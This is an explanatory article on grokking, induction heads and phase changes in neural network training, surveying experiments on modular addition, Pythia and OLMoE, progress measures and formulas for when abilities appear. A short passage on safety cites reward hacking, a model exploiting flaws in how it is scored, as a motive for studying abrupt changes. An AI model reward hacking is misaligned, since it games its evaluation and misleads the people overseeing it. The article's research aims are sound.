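# Sudden capability changes during neural network training: grokking, induction heads and phase changes

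## Sudden change over training steps and over model size

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time, over many thousands of steps, until the network does its task well. Average performance across everything a network does usually improves gradually, but the network can perform a single ability at chance for a long stretch of training and then, within a short interval, perform it well. Researchers have most closely studied two cases of this: grokking, in which a network starts to succeed on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples, and the formation of induction heads, which are components of language models that continue repeated sequences.

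Reports of sudden abilities rest on two kinds of plot. A training plot follows a single network throughout training. A size plot compares finished networks of different sizes or training budgets, and each point is a separate network measured once. The "emergent abilities" that Wei and colleagues described in 2022 come from size plots. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their criterion, which is that models score at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that scale is only one of the axes along which an ability can emerge.

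A capability can jump over training steps but change little with model size, or the reverse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much better language models predict a word late in a text than a word near its start. Early in training, this measure jumped in every model with more than one layer. Yet those models all finished with about the same value, from a tiny two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters (weights). The reverse could happen if a model with one billion parameters finished at 5 percent on some test and a model ten times larger finished at 60 percent. The score would jump between two neighboring points on the size plot, although the larger model may have improved steadily throughout training.

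Both plots can come from one set of runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a public family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size. They gave each model a sequence that began to repeat and looked for the point in training when its top guess for the next item became correct. That point varied between runs and came earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes reached it, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Comparing only the finished models would show success becoming more common with size, but would hide the jump in each successful run.

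### How training works

An experiment in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is small enough to illustrate most of the vocabulary. The researchers trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 plus 20 gives 7. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible questions, about 3,800, for training and kept the rest as test data.

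The split matters because a network can reach a perfect score on its training data in two ways, and only the test data distinguish them. If it memorizes the 3,800 training answers, it does no better than guessing on the other questions. If it generalizes by computing the remainder, it can answer all 12,769.

In one training step, the computer runs the network on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and updates all the weights at once. A weight of 0.500 might become 0.499. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In the addition experiment, every step used the entire set, so each step was one epoch. The run lasted 40,000 steps.

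Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. For each example, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 nats, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. A network that assigns equal probability to 113 answers has a loss of 4.73. The loss changes whenever the probability of the right answer changes, but accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, rises only when the right answer to a question becomes the most probable one. Much of the dispute over sudden abilities concerns this difference.

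Weight decay shrinks the weights throughout training. With the setting that Nanda and colleagues used, it removed a thousandth of each weight's value per step, so a weight that nothing else changed would halve in about 700 steps. A weight stays large only if its size continues to lower the loss.

The random seed is a number that sets the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in seed produce different networks, sometimes very different ones. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds on a counting task. Depending on the seed, performance either rose steadily with model size or jumped suddenly. Plots of performance against model size usually show a single run per size, so readers often cannot tell whether a jump comes from the size or the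 seed.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training. A change can be called sudden only relative to the spacing of checkpoints, because a training plot can't show what happened between them. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of a run, so a rise that took 900 steps may look instantaneous. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, one every 50 steps, but only 14 or 15 of each large model, mostly at intervals that doubled. They acknowledge that this makes the shape of the large models' curves harder to judge.

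### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unhappiness" might become "un" and "happiness". It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in them.

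A standard layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that token and the ones before it, then combines information from them according to those weights. At "she" in "Mary kept the book because she liked it", a head might give most of the weight to "Mary". The MLP works on each position separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

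After its last layer, the transformer produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns these logits into probabilities, and a token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as probable. The addition network had 113 relevant logits, one for each possible answer.

To explain an ability, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as two heads in different layers that jointly continue a repeated phrase. To check that a component matters, they ablate it, which means removing it and measuring what the model loses. Olsson and colleagues, who compare the method to knocking out a gene, set a head's contribution to zero. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) replaced it with the head's average output, because later layers may never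 normally receive a zero. Ablation can also target part of a signal, as when Nanda and colleagues removed individual wave frequencies from the logits.

Barez and colleagues note that ablating an attention head in a finished model shows that the model depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. Showing that requires intervening in the head's formation during training.

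### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of information in the prompt to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. Researchers use the term in two senses, which they measure differently.

In the more familiar sense, a model does a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. Given "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, apple:", it continues with "pomme". Researchers usually measure this by accuracy on such prompts, called few-shot accuracy.

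In the broader sense, in-context learning means that later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones because more text precedes them. Olsson and colleagues measured this by subtracting the average loss at the 50th token of a text from the average loss at the 500th. In their trained models with more than one layer, the loss at the 500th token was about 0.4 nats lower, which is equivalent to giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. This difference jumps during training and then hardly varies with model size. Larger models predict every token better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and after that models of all sizes improve by similar amounts.

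Few-shot accuracy and the difference in loss between early and late tokens can depend on different attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt measured both while ablating heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Removing function vector heads cut few-shot accuracy substantially. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads, provided the strongest function vector heads stayed in place. Induction heads mattered more for the loss difference in models above roughly 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. A claim that in-context learning appears suddenly should therefore specify the measure, because evidence from one may not apply to the other.

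### Phase changes and how to examine them

A phase change is an abrupt change in a model's behavior within a narrow window of training. Olsson and colleagues borrowed the term from physics, comparing the change to ice melting. Phase changes also occur outside language models. Nanda and colleagues cite a study of the game-playing program AlphaZero, which quickly learned many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000. The term is an analogy when applied to neural networks. Physicists describing a phase transition can usually name an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other, and can say what happens as the system grows without limit. Zhao argues that descriptions of phase transitions in networks remain qualitative until someone supplies both.

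The safety concern is that a harmful ability may form between tests at two checkpoints. If it fades before the second test, neither test will detect it. Olsson and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both cite abrupt harmful behavior as a motive for their work, and both give the example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. Barez and colleagues conclude that testing intermediate checkpoints offers limited assurance about the final model.

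Three questions help to sort the cases.

Whether a jump appears can depend on the metric. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, raising its accuracy per digit from 50 to 80 to 95 percent raises its score from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. In Zhao's more general version, a hidden skill grows smoothly with scale *s*, as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and the benchmark reports a pass whenever *z* exceeds a threshold. The reported result then jumps from 0 to 1 without any jump in the skill. Some jumps remain under a smoother measure. In the Pythia runs, Baherwani and colleagues also plotted the probability of the correct token, which rose sharply between neighboring checkpoints too. A metric can also hide jumps. When Nanda and colleagues trained a model on five-digit addition, it learned the digits of the answer in separate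 bursts. One burst, around step 270, was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of an earlier one.

Nanda and colleagues looked for progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a jump and are causally linked to it. The definition requires a causal link because the step count also rises smoothly before every jump but doesn't explain any of them. A jump can be real even when it has a good progress measure. Test accuracy may have gone from near chance to near perfect in a short time, while the mechanism behind it took much longer to develop.

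Predicting when a sudden change will happen is harder than finding gradual change leading up to it. Researchers have typically worked out a mechanism in the finished network, defined a measure from it, and then applied that measure to saved checkpoints. They can't do this in the middle of a run, because the finished network doesn't exist yet. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures could not predict when the jump would come. In a 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence for early warning from a model's internals was still retrospective.

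## Grokking: late generalization and the gradual change beneath it, 2021 to 2026

Researchers at OpenAI first reported grokking at a 2021 workshop, in networks that learned to fill in tables. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiments. Each table gave the result of an operation for every pair of inputs. One operation was division modulo 97, in which *x*/*y* is the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*. The researchers trained a small transformer on some entries of a table and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, so it could work out the missing entries only by finding regularities in the ones it had seen.

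The network was trained on half of the division table and answered nearly all of those questions correctly before step 1,000. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Judged by the usual signs of overfitting, the run had no reason to continue past its first few thousand steps.

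The delay before generalization depended on how much of the table was used for training. Power and colleagues measured this on a table showing how rearrangements of five objects combine. When they trained on 25 to 30 percent of it, a 1 percent decrease in training data raised the median time to reach 99 percent test accuracy by 40 to 50 percent. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. On some operations, the network never generalized within the allotted steps. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, for example, it only memorized the training data, even with 95 percent of the table.

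The accuracy curves do not show what happens during the delay before the network generalizes. Training might search at random among the many weight settings that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalizes, or it might move steadily toward such a setting without any visible effect on accuracy. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found steady movement in a related case. They trained networks to determine whether the number of ones in a few positions of a bit string was odd or even, without specifying which positions counted. Performance stayed flat and then jumped. A mathematical analysis showed that training gradually strengthened the network's response to the right positions rather than searching blindly, although this progress was not visible in the loss or error rate. Nanda and colleagues credit this work with the idea of a progress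 measure, and looked for the same kind of hidden progress in grokking.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1. The network soon fitted the training data but generalized only after around 10,000 epochs. They found that the trained network places numbers around a circle, as on a clock face with 113 positions, and adds them by adding angles.

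1. The network converts each input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, called the frequency. Increasing *a* by 1 moves the point by *k*/113 of a full turn.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs by means of the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). This adds the angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network gets the remainder without a separate calculation.
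3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. The network does this at five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the resulting waves to get the logit for each answer.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. At *k* = 14, the number 50 lies 22/113 of a turn around the circle and 80 lies 103/113 of a turn. These add up to 125/113, or one full turn plus 12/113 of a turn, which is where 17 lies. The cosine for *c* = 17 is therefore 1.

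A single wave would not clearly identify the answer. At *k* = 14, eight steps along the number line make almost exactly one full turn, so the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, 17. Adding the other four frequencies separates them, because all five waves peak together only at the right answer. If the waves have equal weight, they sum to 5 at *c* = 17 but only to about 1.40 at *c* = 25. At *c* = 18 the five cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which sum to about −1.97.

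Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account with ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing all the other frequencies, which had only been adding noise, lowered it by 70 percent. They also identified ten directions in the MLP's output that carry a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27 nats, which is worse than the 4.73 nats from guessing uniformly.

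### Progress before the jump

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they used them to define two measures of the network's progress at earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it is low if the circle method alone can answer the questions. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed, so it is low if the network can answer the training questions from memory.

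The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The ordinary training and test curves barely moved during the middle phase, which lasted 8,000 epochs. But the network's answers to the training questions depended increasingly on the circle method, which made excluded loss rise. The sum of the squared weights fell over the same period, which suggests that weight decay was driving the change.

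Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, after the circuit had formed. Until then, what the network had memorized still affected its answers to new questions. Weight decay removed the memorized answers because the circuit could do the task with smaller weights than they required.

These measures could not have warned of the jump, because they require the key frequencies, which the researchers read from the finished network. Someone watching the run at epoch 3,000 would not have known which five of the 56 possible frequencies to track. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, on a task with a compact solution that a single circuit can carry out.

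### Why generalization comes late

The three phases describe the delay, but researchers disagree about what causes it, and especially about whether it requires weight decay. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, weaker weight decay made the delay much longer. Without weight decay or another form of regularization (a constraint that discourages overfitting), their networks did not grok.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this into a theory. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Training rewards larger logits, because they make right answers more probable, while weight decay penalizes the larger weights needed to produce them. An efficient circuit gets more of the reward for less of the penalty. Grokking then follows from three conditions:

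- The network can fit the training data with a circuit that memorizes or with one that generalizes.
- The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
- The generalizing circuit takes longer to learn.

The network memorizes first because memorizing is quicker. As the generalizing circuit develops, training strengthens it at the expense of the memorizing one. The researchers tested this explanation in a simple simulation containing both circuits. Test loss fell late when the generalizing circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. It never fell when they made the generalizing circuit less efficient, and it fell immediately when both circuits learned at the same speed.

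According to the theory, a memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training dataset grows, because it has to store every additional example. A generalizing circuit does not have to change, because it already gives the right answer for new examples. At some critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if they continued its training on a dataset well below that size. They called this ungrokking, and when they tested it, test accuracy collapsed. This could happen even when the new dataset was a subset of the old one, so the network could lose the ability without seeing any new examples. Close to the critical size, they predicted and found late generalization that stopped partway, in one case at 83 percent test accuracy. As far as they knew, nobody had reported either behavior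 before, so these results support the theory much more strongly than a good fit to familiar curves would.

These results do not show that grokking needs weight decay, and the original example suggests that it does not. Power and colleagues turned off weight decay in their division experiment to emphasize how late generalization can begin. They also trained for up to a million steps, 25 times as long as the main run of Nanda and colleagues. Their usual method updated the weights on random batches of examples, which adds noise to training, and they found that such noise helps networks generalize. Either difference might explain why one group saw grokking without weight decay and the other did not.

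Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed an explanation that does not depend on weight decay. A network bases its answers on features, which are internal quantities it computes from its input. In lazy training, the network hardly changes the features its random initial weights provide and only adjusts how it combines them, which is often enough to fit the training data. In rich training, the features themselves change. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a network starts out lazy, with features that suit the task badly, and learns better ones only after fitting the training data. The dataset must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together. They found evidence for this shift in one-layer transformers and in networks that classify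 handwritten digits.

The two explanations are compatible. The addition network did not start with the features that make up the circle method, and weight decay is one of the things that can push a network toward them. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) say that weight decay triggers or speeds up the shift from lazy to rich training, and that without it the shift tends to come much later and be less sharp.

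Weight decay is not necessary for grokking in general. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyzed a model that groks without it and is simple enough to solve mathematically. The model classifies examples that have one faint feature, which always indicates the right label, and hundreds of random features unrelated to the label. Chance correlations between the random features and the training labels let the model fit much of the training data quickly. It learns to use the faint feature slowly, and halving that feature's strength roughly doubles the delay. Adding weight decay lengthens the delay, and too much of it keeps test accuracy from ever reaching the target. In the addition network, by contrast, more weight decay shortened the delay. However, the model is much simpler than a transformer. It receives the useful feature as an input, while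 the addition network had to construct the circle for itself.

When training does include weight decay, the size of the weights seems to matter a great deal. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a formula for the delay in that setting, under simplifying assumptions. The delay is proportional to

log(*M*/*G*) / (*ηλ*)

where *M* and *G* are the sums of squared weights when the network has memorized and after it has generalized, *η* is the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) and *λ* is the weight decay. Doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the wait. The derivation also makes it a necessary condition that *M* be larger than *G*, since otherwise shrinking the weights would not lead from one solution to the other. The experiments agreed. On a version of the odd-or-even task that Barak and colleagues studied, the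 weights were larger at the end of training than at memorization, and none of the 15 runs showed a delay.

This condition does not apply to training without weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites experiments by Golechha in which networks grokked on images and film reviews while their weights grew.

Once a model had memorized its training data, Truong and colleagues could use the formula to estimate the remaining delay before generalization, with an average error of about 35 percent over 60 seeds. Such an estimate helps in deciding how long to continue a run on a similar task, but it is far from a warning that an unknown ability is about to appear in a large model.

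Weight decay also does not guarantee that a network will generalize. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained five copies of a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, with the same data and weight decay but different random seeds. All five had fitted the training data by step 2,000. Three then took 20,000 to 32,000 more steps to generalize, and a fourth took 210,000 more. The fifth had not generalized when the run ended at step 400,000. Across their experiments, grokking occurred only within a narrow range of weight decay, and too much weight decay could prevent a network from fitting even the training data.

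Failures at the low end of that range are harder to interpret, because a run that has not grokked might do so later. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, trained transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on a small addition task, with 12 seeds per size. At weight decays of 0.1 and 0.3, every run grokked. At 0.01, 10, 8 and 1 of the 12 runs grokked at the three sizes, respectively. Ootani suggests that many of the failed runs may have stopped too early, since such weak weight decay acts slowly. The same doubt applies to any report that networks without weight decay "do not grok".

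### Grokking in a large language model

In all these experiments, a small network saw the same few thousand examples repeatedly. Large language models see most of their training text about once, so it is not obvious that they can grok. Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout its training. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few.

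The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and compared the model's loss on samples of its training text with its accuracy on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They found no global grokking, in which the model would fit most of its training data at one time and improve on most test questions together at a later time. They did report what they call local grokking, in smaller groups of data. For four groups of mathematical texts, the loss settled at a low level 120,000, 365,000, 370,000 and 485,000 steps before the model could reliably answer a matching group of benchmark questions.

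Much of this pattern could come from the way the researchers formed the groups. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), they grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model's answers became and stayed correct, allowing at most one later error. Even if the model mastered questions one at a time at a constant rate, so that its overall accuracy rose in a straight line, this grouping would produce a sharp jump in every group at the checkpoint that defined it. The flat part of the training curves has a similar origin, because the researchers grouped training texts by the point at which their loss became low and stayed within 0.05 of its final value.

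The researchers paired groups of training texts with groups of benchmark questions by similarity of meaning, so the selection does not fix the lags directly. But they concentrated on texts whose loss settled early, which leaves the most room for a benchmark group to come later. Pairing the same groups at random would show how much of the lag depends on the content. The checkpoints are also about 120,000 steps apart, so the shortest lag is a single interval and the true delay could be much shorter.

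Li and colleagues also use "memorized" differently. In the addition experiment, the network had seen every training question thousands of times and could do no better than guess on others. Li and colleagues count a text as memorized when its loss is low and stable, whether or not the model has seen it. Their earliest group met this standard at step 5,000 of about 1.1 million, when OLMoE had processed less than 1 percent of its training data. Unless those texts came first, the model had not yet seen most of them. Low loss on an unseen text is a form of generalization, as the researchers acknowledge. The lag may therefore be between learning to predict mathematical text and learning to solve mathematical problems, which is harder.

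Their evidence about the model's internals depends less on how they grouped the benchmark questions. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, OLMoE continued to change which experts it used for them, and texts from the same field came to follow more similar routes through the layers. Pairs of one mathematical text and one piece of code showed no such trend. A smaller model that the researchers trained from scratch behaved the same way. Route similarity also tracked benchmark accuracy, with correlations of 0.93 or stronger in all four fields, while training loss tracked it much less consistently. But these correlations rest on ten checkpoints at most, and any two quantities that both move steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points.

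## Induction heads: an early jump in language-model training, 2022 to 2026

It is uncertain whether large language models grok, but they go through at least one well-documented sudden change. Early in training, they learn to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Researchers have identified the attention heads that do this, called induction heads, so they can track both the heads and the ability during training, and alter the heads to see whether the ability changes.

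### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens "lamp river seven" and, much later, "lamp" again. Ordinary English gives no reason to expect "river" next, but the earlier passage does. Two attention heads in different layers can make the prediction together:

1. At "river", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and adds a mark to the numbers for "river", meaning "comes after *lamp*". Researchers call this a previous-token head.
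2. At the second "lamp", a head in a later layer looks for a position with the mark "comes after *lamp*". It finds "river" and attends to it. This is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "river" into its output, which raises the logit of "river" as the next token.

If "river" does come next, the same heads predict "seven" after it, so the model can reproduce a whole passage.

An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot readily do this. A head determines where to attend by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. In the first layer, the key at "river" contains no information about "lamp", because no earlier head has copied it there. At the second "lamp", the head can attend to the first "lamp", but copying from that position gives "lamp" again. A single layer is enough only in an exponentially wider model, according to *Predicting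 the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025).

Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different method in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which the first head finds the earlier "lamp" and passes its position to the second head, which attends to the token after it. Weights are much harder to analyze in large models with MLPs, so the researchers define induction heads by behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the head cannot rely on which words usually go together.

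### The jump and its causes

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which was 1 to 2 percent of the way through training for the large models. In the same window, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The training loss also fell more steeply for a while, leaving a visible bump in its curve. Few abilities visibly change this curve, because it averages over everything a model predicts. One-layer models formed no induction heads and had no bump.

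Changes in individual predictions were consistent with copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursley" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This timing does not prove that induction heads caused the improvement. The models might have learned at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads. The order of the training data could also have caused the change, since all models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. But small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change.

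To test the causal link, the researchers made induction heads easier to form. They replaced the key *k*ⱼ at each position *j* with a mixture that includes the key of the token before it:

*s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Training determines a separate value of *s*, between 0 and 1, for each head. With these "smeared keys", a head can find "river" by looking for "lamp", without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should show it, and they did. In two-layer models, the improvement came earlier than it did without smeared keys. The one-layer result shows that the improvement does not require combining heads across layers, although such combinations could still contribute in larger models.

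Ablations gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the loss difference depended on induction heads. Removing these heads also reduced the difference in small models with MLPs, but Olsson and colleagues call that evidence only suggestive. Heads and MLPs can produce an effect jointly, and one head can hide the effect of removing another that does a similar job.

The evidence for the large models is mostly a coincidence in time, because their heads were not ablated. The timing is also imprecise, since each large model has only about one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The 0.4-nat difference could also stay the same while the mechanism behind it changes later in training. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so maintaining the same lead over them may require additional mechanisms.

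In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) intervened in the formation of induction heads by changing the training data. They estimated how much each training example strengthened an induction head, then retrained Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most a tenth of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those examples made the heads form earlier, while leaving out or repeating random examples had little effect. The loss difference between early and late tokens changed along with the heads, both when the influential examples were left out and when they were repeated.

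The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML markup, LaTeX, code and strings of gibberish. Such text might also teach a model other ways to use context, and Chen and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a hidden common cause.

### Few-shot learning depends on other heads

All of this evidence concerns in-context learning in the broader sense, meaning that a model predicts tokens late in the context better than early ones. Few-shot learning often needs more than copying. In the French vocabulary example, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, "pomme".

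Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads can also match and copy approximately. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled a made-up labeling task in which each line paired a month or a color with an animal or a fruit, and the label depended on the combination. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These hand-picked examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but they don't show how much few-shot learning depends on these heads.

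Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads. They identified these heads by averaging each head's output over correct prompts for a task, inserting that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer recovered. A head that produces a large recovery carries information about which task the prompt demonstrates.

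Earlier studies could easily have credited induction heads with few-shot learning that function vector heads were doing, because many heads act partly as both. The strongest function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads without accounting for this overlap, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. When they kept the top function vector heads in place, most of that extra loss disappeared in the larger models.

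In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared abruptly at about step 1,000 of 143,000, whereas function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and then improved slowly throughout training. It therefore showed no jump as sharp as the one Olsson and colleagues found in the loss difference, at least at the eight checkpoints examined.

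Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no function vector heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once and score lower on induction as the other jobs take up more of their attention. A direct test would be to block induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form. Chen and colleagues came close to this with their data interventions, but they tracked only the loss difference.

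A gradual rise in few-shot accuracy could still conceal abrupt changes inside a model. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, trained a small network on three tasks that gave different labels to the same items. Each prompt showed four labeled items from one task and asked for the label of another item. Accuracy rose in three steps:

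- At 30 to 40 percent, the network ignored the examples and chose among the labels it had memorized for that item.
- At about 75 percent, it used the labels in the examples, but not which item each belonged to. This can help it rule out wrong answers.
- At 100 percent, it paired each item with its label and so identified the task.

When Minegishi and colleagues gave the network several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. The researchers attribute the smoother rise to heads that develop different circuits in parallel.

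### Predicting when induction heads form

Estimates of when induction heads form range from 64 million to several billion training tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found that much of this variation depends on how much text a model sees in each training step. They trained 29 models of 50 million to 350 million parameters with various batch sizes and context lengths, and added six Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they identified the step at which its best induction score began to rise. The following formula fits these points:

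*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Here *U* is the number of training steps, *B* is the batch size (sequences per step) and *C* is the context length (tokens per sequence). With 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 1,300 steps. Each step processes 131,072 tokens, so the rise should begin after about 170 million tokens. In their three runs with these settings, the rise began after about 970 steps on average.

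Induction heads therefore form after fewer steps but more tokens when each step processes more tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23 percent but requires about 55 percent more tokens. Doubling the context length cuts the number of steps by about 35 percent but requires about 30 percent more tokens.

Model size had no significant effect on how many training steps the heads took to form. For a model ten times larger, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 percent fewer steps to 33 percent more. This fits poorly with the Pythia runs by Baherwani and colleagues, in which larger models began to continue repeated sequences earlier on average. They measured when a model's top guess became correct, which happens after the heads start to form. But Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size on that kind of accuracy either, so the choice of measure may not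 explain the difference.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both numbers are a step count multiplied by the same batch size and context length. A stricter test fits the formula to four-fifths of the models and predicts the number of steps for the rest. In that test, the formula accounted for 77 to 93 percent of the variation, depending on which models were held out.

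The small models of Olsson and colleagues processed about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. For those settings, the formula puts the jump at about 370 million tokens, well before the window they reported. The models' context length was four times the longest in the data used to fit the formula. The formula also has no term for other settings, such as the learning rate or the number of distinct tokens.

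Even so, this is a forecast in the sense that researchers can calculate *U* before training starts, whereas the progress measures for grokking required the finished network. They can do this only because they have already watched the same heads form in many other models, so the method does not extend to an ability that nobody has seen before.

The formula also assumes that induction heads will form at all, which depends on repetition in the data. Aoyama and colleagues measured two aspects of this repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "the old dog barked and the old cat slept quietly", counting each word as a token, two of the ten words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.2. The second "the" is followed by the same word as the first, but the second "old" is not,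 so the reliability is 0.5.

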